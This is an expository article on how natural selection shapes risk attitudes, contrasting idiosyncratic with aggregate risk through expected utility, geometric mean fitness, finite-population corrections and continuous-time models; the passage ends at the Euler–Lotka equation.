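# The Evolution of Risk Preferences under Aggregate and Idiosyncratic Risk

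## Risk attitudes, reproductive success and the two kinds of risk

Economists and biologists both study which attitudes to risk natural selection would favour, and under what conditions. The question matters to economists because their theories usually take people's preferences as given. It matters to biologists because an animal that chooses where to feed, or a plant whose seeds sprout this year rather than next, runs risks with its offspring. The answer depends largely on whether a risk, whatever its size, strikes individuals separately (idiosyncratic risk) or all of them together (aggregate risk).

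### Gambles and attitudes to risk

A gamble, or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Early mathematicians took the expected value to be what a gamble was worth to anybody. Daniel Bernoulli (1954) argued in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, that a gamble's worth also depends on the wealth of the person who holds it. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. The expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because an extra ducat matters more to the poor man. He therefore proposed averaging utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person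 who gets it, instead of money. He assumed that each small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the outcomes are x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where u is the person's utility function. Expected utility theory says that the person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, when they proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. The most disputed of these, the independence axiom, requires that someone who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers a mixture of *a* with some third option *c* to a mixture of *b* with *c*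 in the same proportions. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) recounts in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that people in experiments violate it systematically.

A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected value, and their utility function is a straight line. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its expected value, and their utility function flattens as wealth rises. A risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble, so a risk-averse person's certainty equivalent is below the expected value. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on an even bet and ends with either 50 or 150. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the square root of 50 × 150, or about 87 ducats, so taking this fair bet is as bad for the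 player as losing about 13 ducats for sure. For a player who owns 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing a little over 6.

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly someone avoids risks proportional to their wealth. It is defined as −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where x is wealth and u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of utility. It is 0 for risk neutrality and 1 for logarithmic utility. A 100-ducat fortune with half of it staked on an even bet, as in the earlier example, is worth a certain 100 ducats at a relative risk aversion of 0, 87 at 1 and 75 at 2. Someone with logarithmic utility would give up the same 13 percent of their wealth to avoid an even bet on half of it, whether they owned a hundred ducats or a million.

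Bernoulli used the same arithmetic to work out who should insure a cargo. A merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. A merchant with less than about 5,043 rubles of other wealth should still buy the insurance, and a richer one should not. The insurer needs a fortune of at least 14,243 rubles for the deal to make sense. Both sides can gain from the trade even though both are averse to risk.

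The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out prospect theory in 1979 to fit the choices people make in experiments. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation, rather than as levels of total wealth. They also show loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. If losses count double, a person will risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if the prize is at least about $200. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so people are cautious about likely gains and willing to gamble to avoid likely losses. The theory also includes probability weighting, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are. This helps to explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Prospect theory belongs to a wider family of theories which,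 as Okasha describes them, multiply each utility by a decision weight that can differ from the true probability, so that even someone with a straight-line utility function may avoid risk. Several evolutionary models try to derive loss aversion and probability weighting from survival thresholds.

### Fitness, types and a running example

In the biological version of the problem, the outcomes are numbers of offspring. An individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, and its relative fitness is that number divided by the population average at the time. A type consists of all individuals that inherit the same rule for choosing between gambles. Selection acts on types, so a rule can become common without anyone calculating anything, as long as its carriers leave more offspring who inherit their rule than others do.

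*On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) starts from the simplest setting, a large population of asexual organisms of two heritable types, with non-overlapping generations and no crowding to limit growth. In each generation, a type multiplies by a growth factor equal to the average fitness of its members. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of that factor per generation. The logarithm is used because growth multiplies across generations. *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)* (Stearns, 2000) gives the example of a genotype with twice the average success in one generation and three times the average in the next, which does six times as well as the average over the two generations, rather than five. A type that triples every generation has a long-run growth rate of ln 3, about 1.10.

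Animals gamble with food more often than directly with offspring, and Okasha gives two reasons why selection might favour caution with food. He imagines an animal choosing between 5 units of food for certain and a gamble that yields 9 units or 1 with equal probability, depending on whether it has to flee a predator. Suppose the number of offspring rises with the square root of food. Then the safe feeder leaves 2.24 offspring on average and the risky one leaves 2, even though both eat the same amount on average. The difference comes from diminishing returns to food, as with money in the example of the pauper's lottery ticket. Variation in the number of offspring can also be a disadvantage in itself, even if that number rises linearly with food. Stating the gamble in offspring rather than food helps isolate this second effect.

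From here on, the example is a choice between 3 offspring for sure and a lottery that gives 1 or 6 offspring with equal chance. The lottery's arithmetic mean is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5, and its geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 6, about 2.45. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would give the same final size as a sequence of varying ones. A family line that multiplies by 1 in one generation and by 6 in the next grows sixfold, the same as if it had multiplied by about 2.45 twice. Both means of the sure option are 3, so the lottery has a higher arithmetic mean but a lower geometric mean.

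The lottery's certainty equivalent for a person is 3.5 if their relative risk aversion is 0 and 2.45 if it is 1. Someone with a relative risk aversion of about 0.48 would be indifferent between the two options.

Lotteries over offspring differ from the choices that economists study, since people choose between foods, jobs and investments and seldom count prospective children. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why selection might leave individuals with tastes for food and other goods rather than for offspring as such. A parent has too few offspring to learn from experience which choices produce more. In their example, one option gives 2 offspring with probability two thirds and 1 otherwise, and another option has the odds reversed. An individual that tries each once and then commits to whichever did better (tossing a coin after a tie) picks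 the worse option a third of the time, while one that inherits a liking for the better option never picks it. The argument is good, but it makes any claim about modern attitudes to money depend on a further assumption about how resources once turned into offspring.

### Idiosyncratic and aggregate risk

Risk is idiosyncratic when its outcomes are independent across individuals, and aggregate when the outcome is the same for everyone exposed. Robson and Robalino compare idiosyncratic risk to people each flipping their own coin, and aggregate risk to a single giant coin that decides for everybody. The risk of breaking a leg while hunting is idiosyncratic, because one hunter's accident doesn't make anyone else more likely to break a leg. The risk of a drought that dries up every water hole in the region is aggregate.

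An individual can face the same odds of dying under idiosyncratic and aggregate risk. Okasha compares a 5 percent yearly chance of death from a predator with a 5 percent yearly chance of a winter that kills the whole population. Among a thousand animals, predators would kill about fifty every year, whereas the winter would kill none in most years and all of them about once in twenty years.

The running lottery can carry either kind of risk. If a thousand individuals each flip their own coin, about five hundred leave 1 offspring and about five hundred leave 6. If one coin decides for all of them, they all leave 1 or all leave 6. Each individual faces the same probabilities in both cases, and the two means are also the same.

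Few real risks are purely aggregate or purely idiosyncratic. An infectious disease spreads through a community but spares some households, and a poor rainy season hurts a family with stored grain less than its neighbours. Okasha therefore treats the pure cases as the ends of a spectrum. A risk's severity does not determine its type, since a mild frost is an aggregate risk and a fatal fall is an idiosyncratic one.

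In a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested that the distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk might explain why people worry so little about car accidents and heart attacks compared with war, ecological collapse or a plague. He offered no data, and these dangers differ in many other ways, such as how familiar they are and how much control people feel they have. Human ancestors clearly faced aggregate risk on a large scale. Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 genetic study which infers that the ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed there for some 100,000 years. An episode that long also fits poorly with most of the models, which assume that each generation's luck is independent of the last.

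### How the question arose

Bernoulli's rule prices a gamble at the geometric mean of the fortunes a person might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, minus the starting fortune. Stearns points out that replacing those fortunes with reproductive success in successive generations gives, in principle, the biologists' geometric mean fitness.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) also used the logarithm of wealth, this time to work out how much a gambler with inside information should bet. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler chooses the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore the long-run growth rate of wealth. For an even-money bet that wins with probability q, this means staking the fraction 2q − 1 of current wealth, or a fifth when q is 60 percent.

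Kelly's logarithm appears because the gambler bets his winnings again, so gains and losses multiply. Kelly noted that, unlike Bernoulli's, it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should simply maximise his expected winnings. In evolution, gains and losses multiply in the same way because offspring go on to reproduce.

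Population biologists took up the problem in the 1960s. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), Dan Cohen calculated what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year, with the rest lying dormant, to maximise long-term growth when conditions vary. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. In the 1970s the population geneticist John Gillespie developed the idea that selection acts against variance in the number of offspring as well as against a low average.

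Stearns concludes that economists generally had the ideas first and that biologists sometimes developed them further. Cohen had noted the similarity to investment theory, but Stearns finds no trace of economics in Gillespie's 1974 paper. The economist Arthur Robson brought the two literatures together in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), where he asked which attitude to risk is fittest. He found that a fixed environment favours maximising expected offspring, which yields expected utility theory, and that a randomly varying one favours individuals who are less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to aggregate risk. Okasha wrote in 2011 that there had still been few attempts to connect the two fields.

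### Models and observations as evidence

A model of this kind shows which type would take over under stated assumptions about inheritance, the timing of births and which individuals share the same luck, but not whether those assumptions held for any real ancestor. The results are sensitive to the assumptions. For example, Robson and Robalino describe a continuous-time model, with birth and death rates that do not vary with age, in which selection treats aggregate and idiosyncratic risk the same. They conclude that theory alone cannot settle the matter, and that one has to look at whether people do prefer idiosyncratic risk.

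Choice experiments, surveys and market data can show whether animals and people have the predicted preferences, but those preferences may have come from learning or culture instead of selection. Okasha mentions experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom in much the same pattern as people, which he takes to suggest a common evolutionary origin. The inference is reasonable but not compelling, because the same pattern could arise if both species learn in similar ways.

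Microbes allow a more direct test. Their generations are short enough for a researcher to impose a risk, let types compete and see which one spreads, although a bacterium's inherited response is very different from a person's decision about a pension. Studies of foraging societies record how people cope with failed hunts and bad seasons in conditions closer to ancestral ones, but researchers cannot impose those risks experimentally. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, acknowledges the danger of "just-so" stories, explanations made up after the fact to fit one particular behaviour. He thinks general and complete models are less open to this criticism. The evolutionary prediction also has the merit that economists had not been looking for a difference between attitudes to aggregate and idiosyncratic risk before the theory led them to it.

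## Why individual risk averages out and shared risk compounds

The offspring of a type's members add up within a generation, while the type's growth factors multiply across generations. Idiosyncratic (individual) risk affects the sum and aggregate (shared) risk affects the product, so a bad draw does more lasting damage when the risk is aggregate.

### Averaging across individuals

When a thousand individuals of a type that always chooses the running lottery of 1 or 6 offspring each toss their own coin, they leave 3,500 offspring between them on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is 2.5 for one member's result but only 2.5 × √1,000, or about 79, for the total, because lucky and unlucky members largely offset each other. The type therefore multiplies by 3.5, give or take 0.08. With a million members, the margin shrinks to 0.0025. By the law of large numbers,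 the average of many independent draws settles near the expected value, so almost all of the risk averages out within a single generation.

The type grows at the lottery's arithmetic mean, 3.5 per generation. After ten generations it has 3.5¹⁰, or about 275,855, descendants for every founding member, while a type that takes 3 offspring for sure has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Heller and Nehama (2023) note in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that all idiosyncratic lotteries with the same expected value give the same long-run growth rate. For example, a type whose members each independently leave 1 or 5 offspring with equal chance grows as fast as one whose members all leave 3.

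This argument assumes that a type has many members, but a new type starts with few. Robson's 1996 paper therefore uses a branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring and a family line can die out. Suppose a single founder and all its descendants each have an independent, equal chance of leaving 0 or 7 offspring. The line dies out about half the time, nearly always in the first generation. If it survives, it soon has enough members to multiply by about 3.5 each generation. Robson found that the type with the highest expected offspring still comes to dominate, as long as the whole population does not go extinct.

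### Multiplying across generations

Now let one coin decide for the whole type, so that a larger population gives no protection. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the growth factors in successive generations, the type's size after t generations is its initial size N₀ times W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₜ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

ln Nₜ = ln N₀ + ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln Wₜ

If each generation's luck is independent of the last and the odds stay the same, the law of large numbers applies to this sum. Autzen and Okasha show that the average of the logarithms then approaches its expected value, E(ln W), which is the type's long-run growth rate.

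For the running lottery, E(ln W) is (ln 1 + ln 6)/2, or about 0.896, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, 2.45. The sure option's rate is higher, at 1.099. If five of ten tosses come up 6, the lottery type has 6⁵ = 7,776 descendants per founder, less than a seventh of the safe type's 59,049. The order of good and bad generations does not affect the lottery type's total.

Variation between generations lowers long-run growth even when it leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, compare a shared gamble, in which everyone has either 2 or 4 offspring, with a sure 3. Over two generations, the gamble multiplies the population by 8 if each outcome occurs once, while the sure option multiplies it by 9. In general, variation lowers growth because the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, so a fall from 3 to 2 reduces the logarithm by more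 than a rise from 3 to 4 increases it.

Heller and Nehama credit Lewontin and Cohen (1969) with showing that a lottery gives a higher growth rate when its risk is idiosyncratic than when everyone shares the same outcome. Under idiosyncratic risk, the law of large numbers makes the average number of offspring predictable within each generation, before the growth factors multiply. Under aggregate risk, it can apply only across generations, so it makes the average logarithm of the growth factor predictable instead.

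### A criterion for mixed risks

Robson gives a criterion that covers any combination of idiosyncratic and aggregate risk. For each state of the environment, such as a wet or a dry year, average the offspring over the individuals' separate luck. Take the logarithm of that average. Then average the logarithms over the states, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, selection favours the type with the highest value of

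Σₛ πₛ ln( Σₖ qₖₛ ψ(xₖₛ) )

Here πₛ is the probability of state s, qₖₛ is the probability that an individual in that state gets the bundle of goods xₖₛ, and ψ converts goods into expected offspring. With only one possible state, the criterion amounts to maximising expected offspring. If everyone in a given state gets the same bundle, it amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of offspring.

The running lottery can also illustrate risk that is only partly shared. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that an individual has a 75 percent chance of leaving 6 offspring in a good year and a 25 percent chance in a bad one. Each individual still faces even odds overall. The type averages 4.75 offspring per member in good years and 2.25 in bad ones, so it typically grows by a factor of √(4.75 × 2.25), or 3.27, per generation. The table gives this growth factor for several degrees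 of sharing. Its last column gives the relative risk aversion that would make a person value the lottery at that factor.

| Chance of 6 offspring, good year / bad year | Correlation between two members' offspring | Typical growth factor | Equivalent relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 3.27 | 0.23 |
| 85% / 15% | 0.49 | 3.03 | 0.45 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.81 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
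| 100% / 0% | 1 | 2.45 | 1 |

Selection would favour the lottery over the sure 3 until the correlation between individuals' outcomes reaches 0.52, because the lottery's higher mean makes up for a good deal of shared variation.

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which individuals choose between two actions. Risk aversion evolves if reproductive risk is correlated across a generation; otherwise, risk neutrality does. The degree of risk aversion depends on the statistical properties of reproduction, so different environments produce different utility functions. A later experimental study, *To maximize or randomize?*, draws on their result for environments that mix shared and individual risk, and adds that people may not be able to tell the two apart in everyday decisions. If ancestors could recognise shared risks, selection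 should have made them cautious about those and risk-neutral about the rest. Otherwise, it could only have given them a single, intermediate attitude to all risks, which would depend on the mixture they faced.

### A preference for the worse odds

Under Robson's criterion, natural selection can favor a gamble that looks worse to the individual taking it. At even odds, an aggregate lottery over 1 or 6 offspring first-order stochastically dominates an idiosyncratic lottery over 1 or 5, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given number of offspring, and for some numbers a higher one. An individual that cares only about its own offspring would therefore prefer the aggregate lottery, and nearly every theory of rational choice rules out picking the dominated one. Yet the type that takes the idiosyncratic lottery grows by a factor of 3 per generation, and the type that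 takes the aggregate one by a factor of 2.45. After ten generations, they typically have 59,049 and 7,776 descendants per founder.

Robson reported in 1996 that selection can favour such a choice, and that the criterion does not satisfy the expected utility theorem. Under expected utility theory, a gamble's value depends only on the probabilities of its outcomes for the person who takes it. Under Robson's criterion, the same odds have different values depending on what happens to everyone else. He therefore describes the resulting preferences as interdependent, though they need not involve any concern for others. An individual could just dislike gambles whose outcome it would share with others.

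### From food to offspring

The function ψ allows for diminishing returns to food, which favour caution even if all the risk is idiosyncratic. In Okasha's square-root example, the gamble on 9 units or 1 gives as many offspring on average as a sure 4 units. If the risk is aggregate, the typical growth factor is √(3 × 1), about 1.73, the same as for a sure 3 units. The gamble's expected value is 5 units, so diminishing returns make it worth one unit less, and aggregate risk lowers its worth by another unit.

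The same calculation works if offspring are proportional to other powers of food, xᵃ. The logarithm of offspring is then a × ln x plus a constant, so under purely aggregate risk selection favours a relative risk aversion of 1 towards food, whatever the value of a. Under purely idiosyncratic risk it favours 1 − a, which is 0.5 for the square root and 0 if offspring are proportional to food. Individuals that followed Bernoulli's logarithmic rule for shared risks would therefore do well under quite different relationships between resources and reproduction.

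### The case for logarithmic utility

In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that logarithmic utility gives the best growth rate, and set out to prove that the population share of every type with a different preference shrinks toward zero. This second claim is stronger than saying that the logarithmic type leads in the long run, since a type could lead forever while its rivals kept a constant share.

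Sinn's proof tracks the gap between the logarithms of two types' sizes. Suppose type A maximises the expected logarithm of offspring and type B does not, so A gains at least some fixed amount on B in an average generation. A's expected lead then grows in proportion to the number of generations. If luck is independent from one generation to the next, the variance of the lead also grows in proportion to that number, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random quantity lies more than a given distance from its mean is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance. Since the expected lead outgrows its standard deviation, the probability that B is at least as large as A falls towards zero.

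In the running example, the type that takes the sure 3 gains an average of about 0.20 log units per generation on the type that takes the aggregate lottery, with a standard deviation of about 0.90. Chebyshev's inequality implies that the lottery type has at most about a 20 percent chance of being ahead after 100 generations. The exact chance is about 1 percent. The bound is loose because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution.

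Sinn's published proof has a small error: it limits the variance of the difference between the two growth factors, but the calculation needs a limit on the variance of the difference between their logarithms. The first limit does not guarantee the second if growth factors can come arbitrarily close to zero, where the logarithm falls without limit. The argument holds if growth factors stay between two fixed positive bounds, a mild requirement for a model that already excludes extinction.

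Sinn excludes it because an extinct type cannot recover. If one coin toss each generation gives every member of a type either 0 or 7 offspring, the mean is again 3.5, but the type has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten generations. No growth rate can make up for a fixed chance of complete loss in every generation. He concludes that selection first favors types that avoid such losses, and that growth rates matter only among those types.

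Sinn's result applies when all carriers of a preference make the same choice. Under aggregate risk, a type whose members split between the options can grow even faster. To apply the result to money, Sinn also assumes that the number of surviving children is proportional to a parent's resources, as Malthus thought. He notes that at high levels of wealth, fertility limits the number of children, and selection would then favour a relative risk aversion above 1.

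Sinn also claims that evolution could have produced the expected utility rule, including the independence axiom, which people violate in experiments. The apparent contradiction with Robson comes from their different assumptions. In his proof, Sinn assumes that all members of a gene pool have the same luck. Without idiosyncratic risk, Robson's criterion is expected utility with a logarithmic function. It conflicts with expected utility theory only when some of the risk is idiosyncratic.

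Sinn argues informally that people can be fairly risk neutral about individual risk if many others carry the same genes. He suggests that this may help to explain why most individual risks to wealth remain uninsured and why some people risk their lives for a community. He acknowledges that insurers' difficulty in telling good risks from bad is a powerful explanation for missing insurance markets. His suggestion about genes is speculative, and people commonly insure their houses against fire, a largely individual risk.

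Sinn was also struck by the resemblance between Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function and the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, according to which the perceived strength of a sound, a light or a weight rises with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. He could not say whether the two have a common cause, and his proof does not depend on the answer.

### Expected size and typical size

One objection to the geometric mean is that the lottery type has the same expected size whether the risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate. After ten generations, that size is 3.5¹⁰, or 275,855 per founder, nearly five times that of the safe type. If selection favours the type that leaves the most descendants, one might expect it to favour the aggregate lottery too.

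The expected size is an average over all possible histories, and a few very lucky ones account for most of it. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. Every generation draws a 6 in only one of these, which leaves the type with more than 60 million descendants per founder. That single history contributes 59,049 to the expected size, as much as the safe type's entire population per founder. Histories with eight or more 6s make up about 5 percent of all histories but contribute 84 percent of the expected size. In 62 percent of histories, the lottery type ends with 7,776 descendants per founder or fewer.

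A population lives through only one history, so a type facing aggregate risk can't obtain the expected value by averaging over many histories, as a type facing idiosyncratic risk does by averaging over its members. Over a long history, about half of the generations draw a 6. Histories with 80 or 90 percent 6s keep the expected value high, but they become less likely as the number of generations grows. The lottery type is larger than the safe type in 17 percent of histories after ten generations, but in only about 1 percent after a hundred. Sinn argues more generally that a risk-neutral type has the highest expected size, yet its share of the population almost certainly goes to zero.

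*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses the central limit theorem to show that the average logarithm of growth tends to a normal distribution whose variance shrinks over time, so the growth rate of a typical history becomes predictable. For the aggregate lottery over 100 generations, this average has a mean of 0.896 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The population's size is still very uncertain, because five more 6s than usual, which is one standard deviation, multiply it by 7,776. But by then the safe type's advantage has grown to a factor of about e²⁰, or several hundred million, so such luck rarely changes which type is more numerous.

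An individual in the lottery type still has an expected 3.5 offspring in each generation. Brennan and Lo write that under aggregate risk, selection can favour behaviour that is worse for the individual but better for the population. The model does not assume that individuals sacrifice themselves for a group, though this wording could suggest it. Members of the lottery type have most of their offspring when the rest of their type does too, so each child is a smaller share of the next generation. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) argues that ordinary selection among individuals with correlated luck can produce what looks like selection among groups.

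Lewontin and Cohen warned that a population's expected size can grow even when the population is almost sure to die out, which follows from the same arithmetic. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, reproduced this effect in simulations of populations that began with 100 individuals. They fixed the arithmetic mean of growth at 1.005 and the better of two growth factors at 1.29. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, the worse factor is 0.72 and the geometric mean is about 0.96. When they made good conditions more frequent, the worse factor had to be even lower to keep the mean fixed, and nearly all the populations died out. The mean size still grew because of a few exceptional runs.

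Geometric mean fitness determines which type becomes common in the long run, but their simulations also show that it does not measure survival over a century or a millennium. In another set of runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95, so that every population was sure to die out eventually, and made growth more variable. More populations were still alive after 100 generations when growth varied more. A shrinking population has more to gain from a lucky run than a growing one, so two types with the same geometric mean can have different chances of lasting through a given period.

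The genotype with the higher long-run growth rate can also take a long time to take over. Autzen and Okasha cite an example by the geneticist Russell Lande in which two genotypes differ only slightly in long-run growth rate. The better one eventually takes over, but for a long time it has a substantial probability of being close to extinction. In the running lottery example, the options differ greatly, so the outcome is clear within a hundred generations or so. With smaller differences it takes much longer, and the odds in an environment may not stay the same for that long.

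### Individual risk in small populations

Idiosyncratic risk averages out completely only in an infinite population. In 1974 Gillespie showed that in a finite population, individual variation lowers a type's fitness by an amount inversely proportional to population size.

Suppose that in a population of ten, five individuals take the running lottery, each with its own coin, and five take the sure 3. Ten randomly chosen offspring survive to form the next generation. The safe individuals leave 15 offspring and the lottery takers leave 17.5 on average, which would be 53.8 percent of the total. But the lottery takers' share, averaged over the possible tosses, is only 52.4 percent, because good luck raises the number of competitors for the ten places and so helps less than equally large bad luck hurts. The best result, 30 offspring, gives them 67 percent of the total, 13 points above 53.8, and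 the worst, 5 offspring, gives them 25 percent, 29 points below. With 500 individuals of each type, the average share rises to 53.8 percent.

Gillespie's formula for a type's effective fitness is μ − σ²/N, where μ is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance between individuals in the same generation and N is the size of the whole population. It applies to asexual populations of constant size with non-overlapping generations, when the types differ only slightly. It also requires μ to be close to 1, so offspring numbers have to be rescaled first. The idiosyncratic lottery over 1 or 5 offspring has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. Dividing offspring by 3 gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 4/9, or 0.44. The risk then lowers effective fitness by about 0.044 for N = 10 and about 0.0004 for N = 1,000. To match a guaranteed 3 offspring, such a lottery would need a mean of about 3.13 for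 N = 10 and about 3.001 for N = 1,000.

Skipping the rescaling can reverse the answer. In a population of ten, the lottery over 1 or 6 has an effective fitness of 3.5 − 6.25/10 = 2.875 in raw numbers, which is less than the sure option's 3. When offspring are divided by 3, the lottery has 1.167 − 0.069 = 1.10 and the sure option has 1. The lottery type is fitter, as the five-and-five example shows.

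Gillespie (1975), in *Natural Selection for within-Generation Variance in Offspring Number II. Discrete Haploid Models*, traced the effect to a modelling choice. The standard theory of genetic drift, the random change in a type's frequency, assumes that parents contribute to an infinite pool of gametes from which the next generation is drawn at random, which removes chance differences between parents. If the pool instead consists of the offspring that parents actually have, selection also acts on variance in offspring number.

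Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, notes that larger populations favour a type with both a higher mean and a higher variance in offspring number. For instance, an idiosyncratic lottery over 1 or 5.1 offspring has a mean of 3.05. By Gillespie's formula, it beats a sure 3 in a population of more than about 28 and loses to it in a smaller one.

Biologists paid little attention to this effect for decades. Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, think this was probably because people generally believed that natural populations are large. Even in the ancestral bottleneck of about 1,000 individuals that Robson and Robalino mention, the lottery over 1 or 5 would have lowered fitness by only about 0.04 percent per generation. Researchers still use the correction where populations are small. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased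 social learning*, for example, uses it to compare individuals who learn for themselves with individuals who copy others.

Finite population size also complicates the result for aggregate risk. Autzen and Okasha describe a model by Stephen Proulx and Troy Day in which reef fish compete for a limited number of sites in a varying environment. When there are few sites, the best predictor of a type's success is its fixation probability, the chance that the type, starting out rare, eventually takes over the whole population. As the number of sites grows, predictions based on the geometric mean become correct.

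Shpak and Proulx (2006) summarise several models of individual variance with the same 1/N rule, but it took a further step to put both kinds of risk into one formula. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, derived the effective fitness of a type as

μ − ρη²/2 − (1 − ρ)η²/N

Here η² is the total variance in offspring number across individuals and generations, and ρ is the correlation between two members of the type in the same generation. If ρ is 0, only Gillespie's 1/N penalty remains. If ρ is 1, the penalty is half the variance, however large the population. Subtracting this penalty from the mean approximates the geometric mean well when growth factors vary moderately around 1.

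In one of Schreiber's examples, a plant-like type has a fitness of 1 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones. If wet and dry conditions are equally likely, its mean fitness is 0.8 and the variance is 0.04. When every individual experiences the same weather, the formula gives 0.78, close to the exact geometric mean of 0.775. When each individual in a population of 500 experiences its own conditions, the formula gives 0.7999.

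The formula also shows that in a large population, even a small correlation between individuals makes aggregate risk matter more than individual risk. The two are equally harmful to a type when this correlation, ρ, is 2/(N + 2), which is 0.17 for a population of ten but only 0.002 for a population of a thousand.

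## How continuous time, age and inherited luck change the result

The running lottery assumes that everyone reproduces once, at the same moment, and then dies, and that a parent's luck doesn't affect its children's. But people have children over several decades, and a family that finds good land may keep it. Economists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time. In some of the resulting models, aggregate risk reduces long-run growth no more than idiosyncratic risk does, while in others its disadvantage is much larger than in the lottery.

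### Gambles over rates

In Robatto and Szentes (2017), *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, the population grows continuously and faces two types of aggregate risk. Environmental variations change the birth and death rates, while natural disasters reduce the population all at once. In an interview with Becker (2017), in *How We Face Risk*, Roberto Robatto gave food and water shortages as examples of environmental variations, and earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters. The model predicts that individuals have the same attitude to aggregate and idiosyncratic risk when the aggregate risk comes from environmental variations, but tolerate aggregate risk less than idiosyncratic risk when it comes from disasters.

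The reason is that the logarithm of population size is linear in growth rates. A population that grows at rate r for t years multiplies by e^(rt). If it spends t₁ years at rate r₁ and t₂ years at rate r₂, then

ln N = ln N₀ + r₁t₁ + r₂t₂

In continuous time, long-run growth depends only on the average growth rate. For example, a population that grows at 4 percent in good years and not at all in bad ones, with fifty of each in a century, multiplies by e², or about 7.4. It would grow by the same factor at a steady 2 percent, or if nobody died and a constantly changing half of its members had a birth rate of 4 percent while the rest had none. Growth is less even when everyone shares the good and bad years, but the long-run rate is the same.

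Diminishing returns to food still produce caution, but now equally for aggregate and idiosyncratic risk. In Okasha's example of a gamble on 9 units of food or 1, suppose that the birth rate, rather than the number of offspring, rises with the square root of food. The gamble then gives the same average birth rate as a sure 4 units, whether or not everyone shares the outcome. In the one-generation model, the shared gamble was equivalent to only a sure 3 units.

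Disasters work differently because they multiply the population by a fraction. Suppose each flood leaves either 90 percent or 10 percent of people alive, with equal chance. Over many floods, the typical surviving fraction is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent per flood. If each person instead had an independent, even chance of facing 90 percent or 10 percent survival odds, about half would survive each flood.

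Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, point out that an aggregate gamble can be described as a lottery over offspring or over growth rates. The shared lottery over 1 or 6 offspring is also a lottery over growth rates of 0 and 1.79 per generation. A population facing it grows more slowly than one with a sure 3.5 offspring, the average of 1 and 6, but as fast as one with a sure growth rate of 0.896, the average of the two rates, which corresponds to 2.45 offspring. The lottery is the same under both descriptions, but the sure option with the average outcome differs. Selection still favours a sure 3 offspring over the shared lottery under either description.

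### The delay before the first birth

Robatto and Szentes's equivalence holds when birth and death rates are the same at all ages. Robson and Samuelson let them vary with age, using the Euler–Lotka equation, a standard tool of demography:

1 = ∫ e^(−λa) pₐ μₐ da

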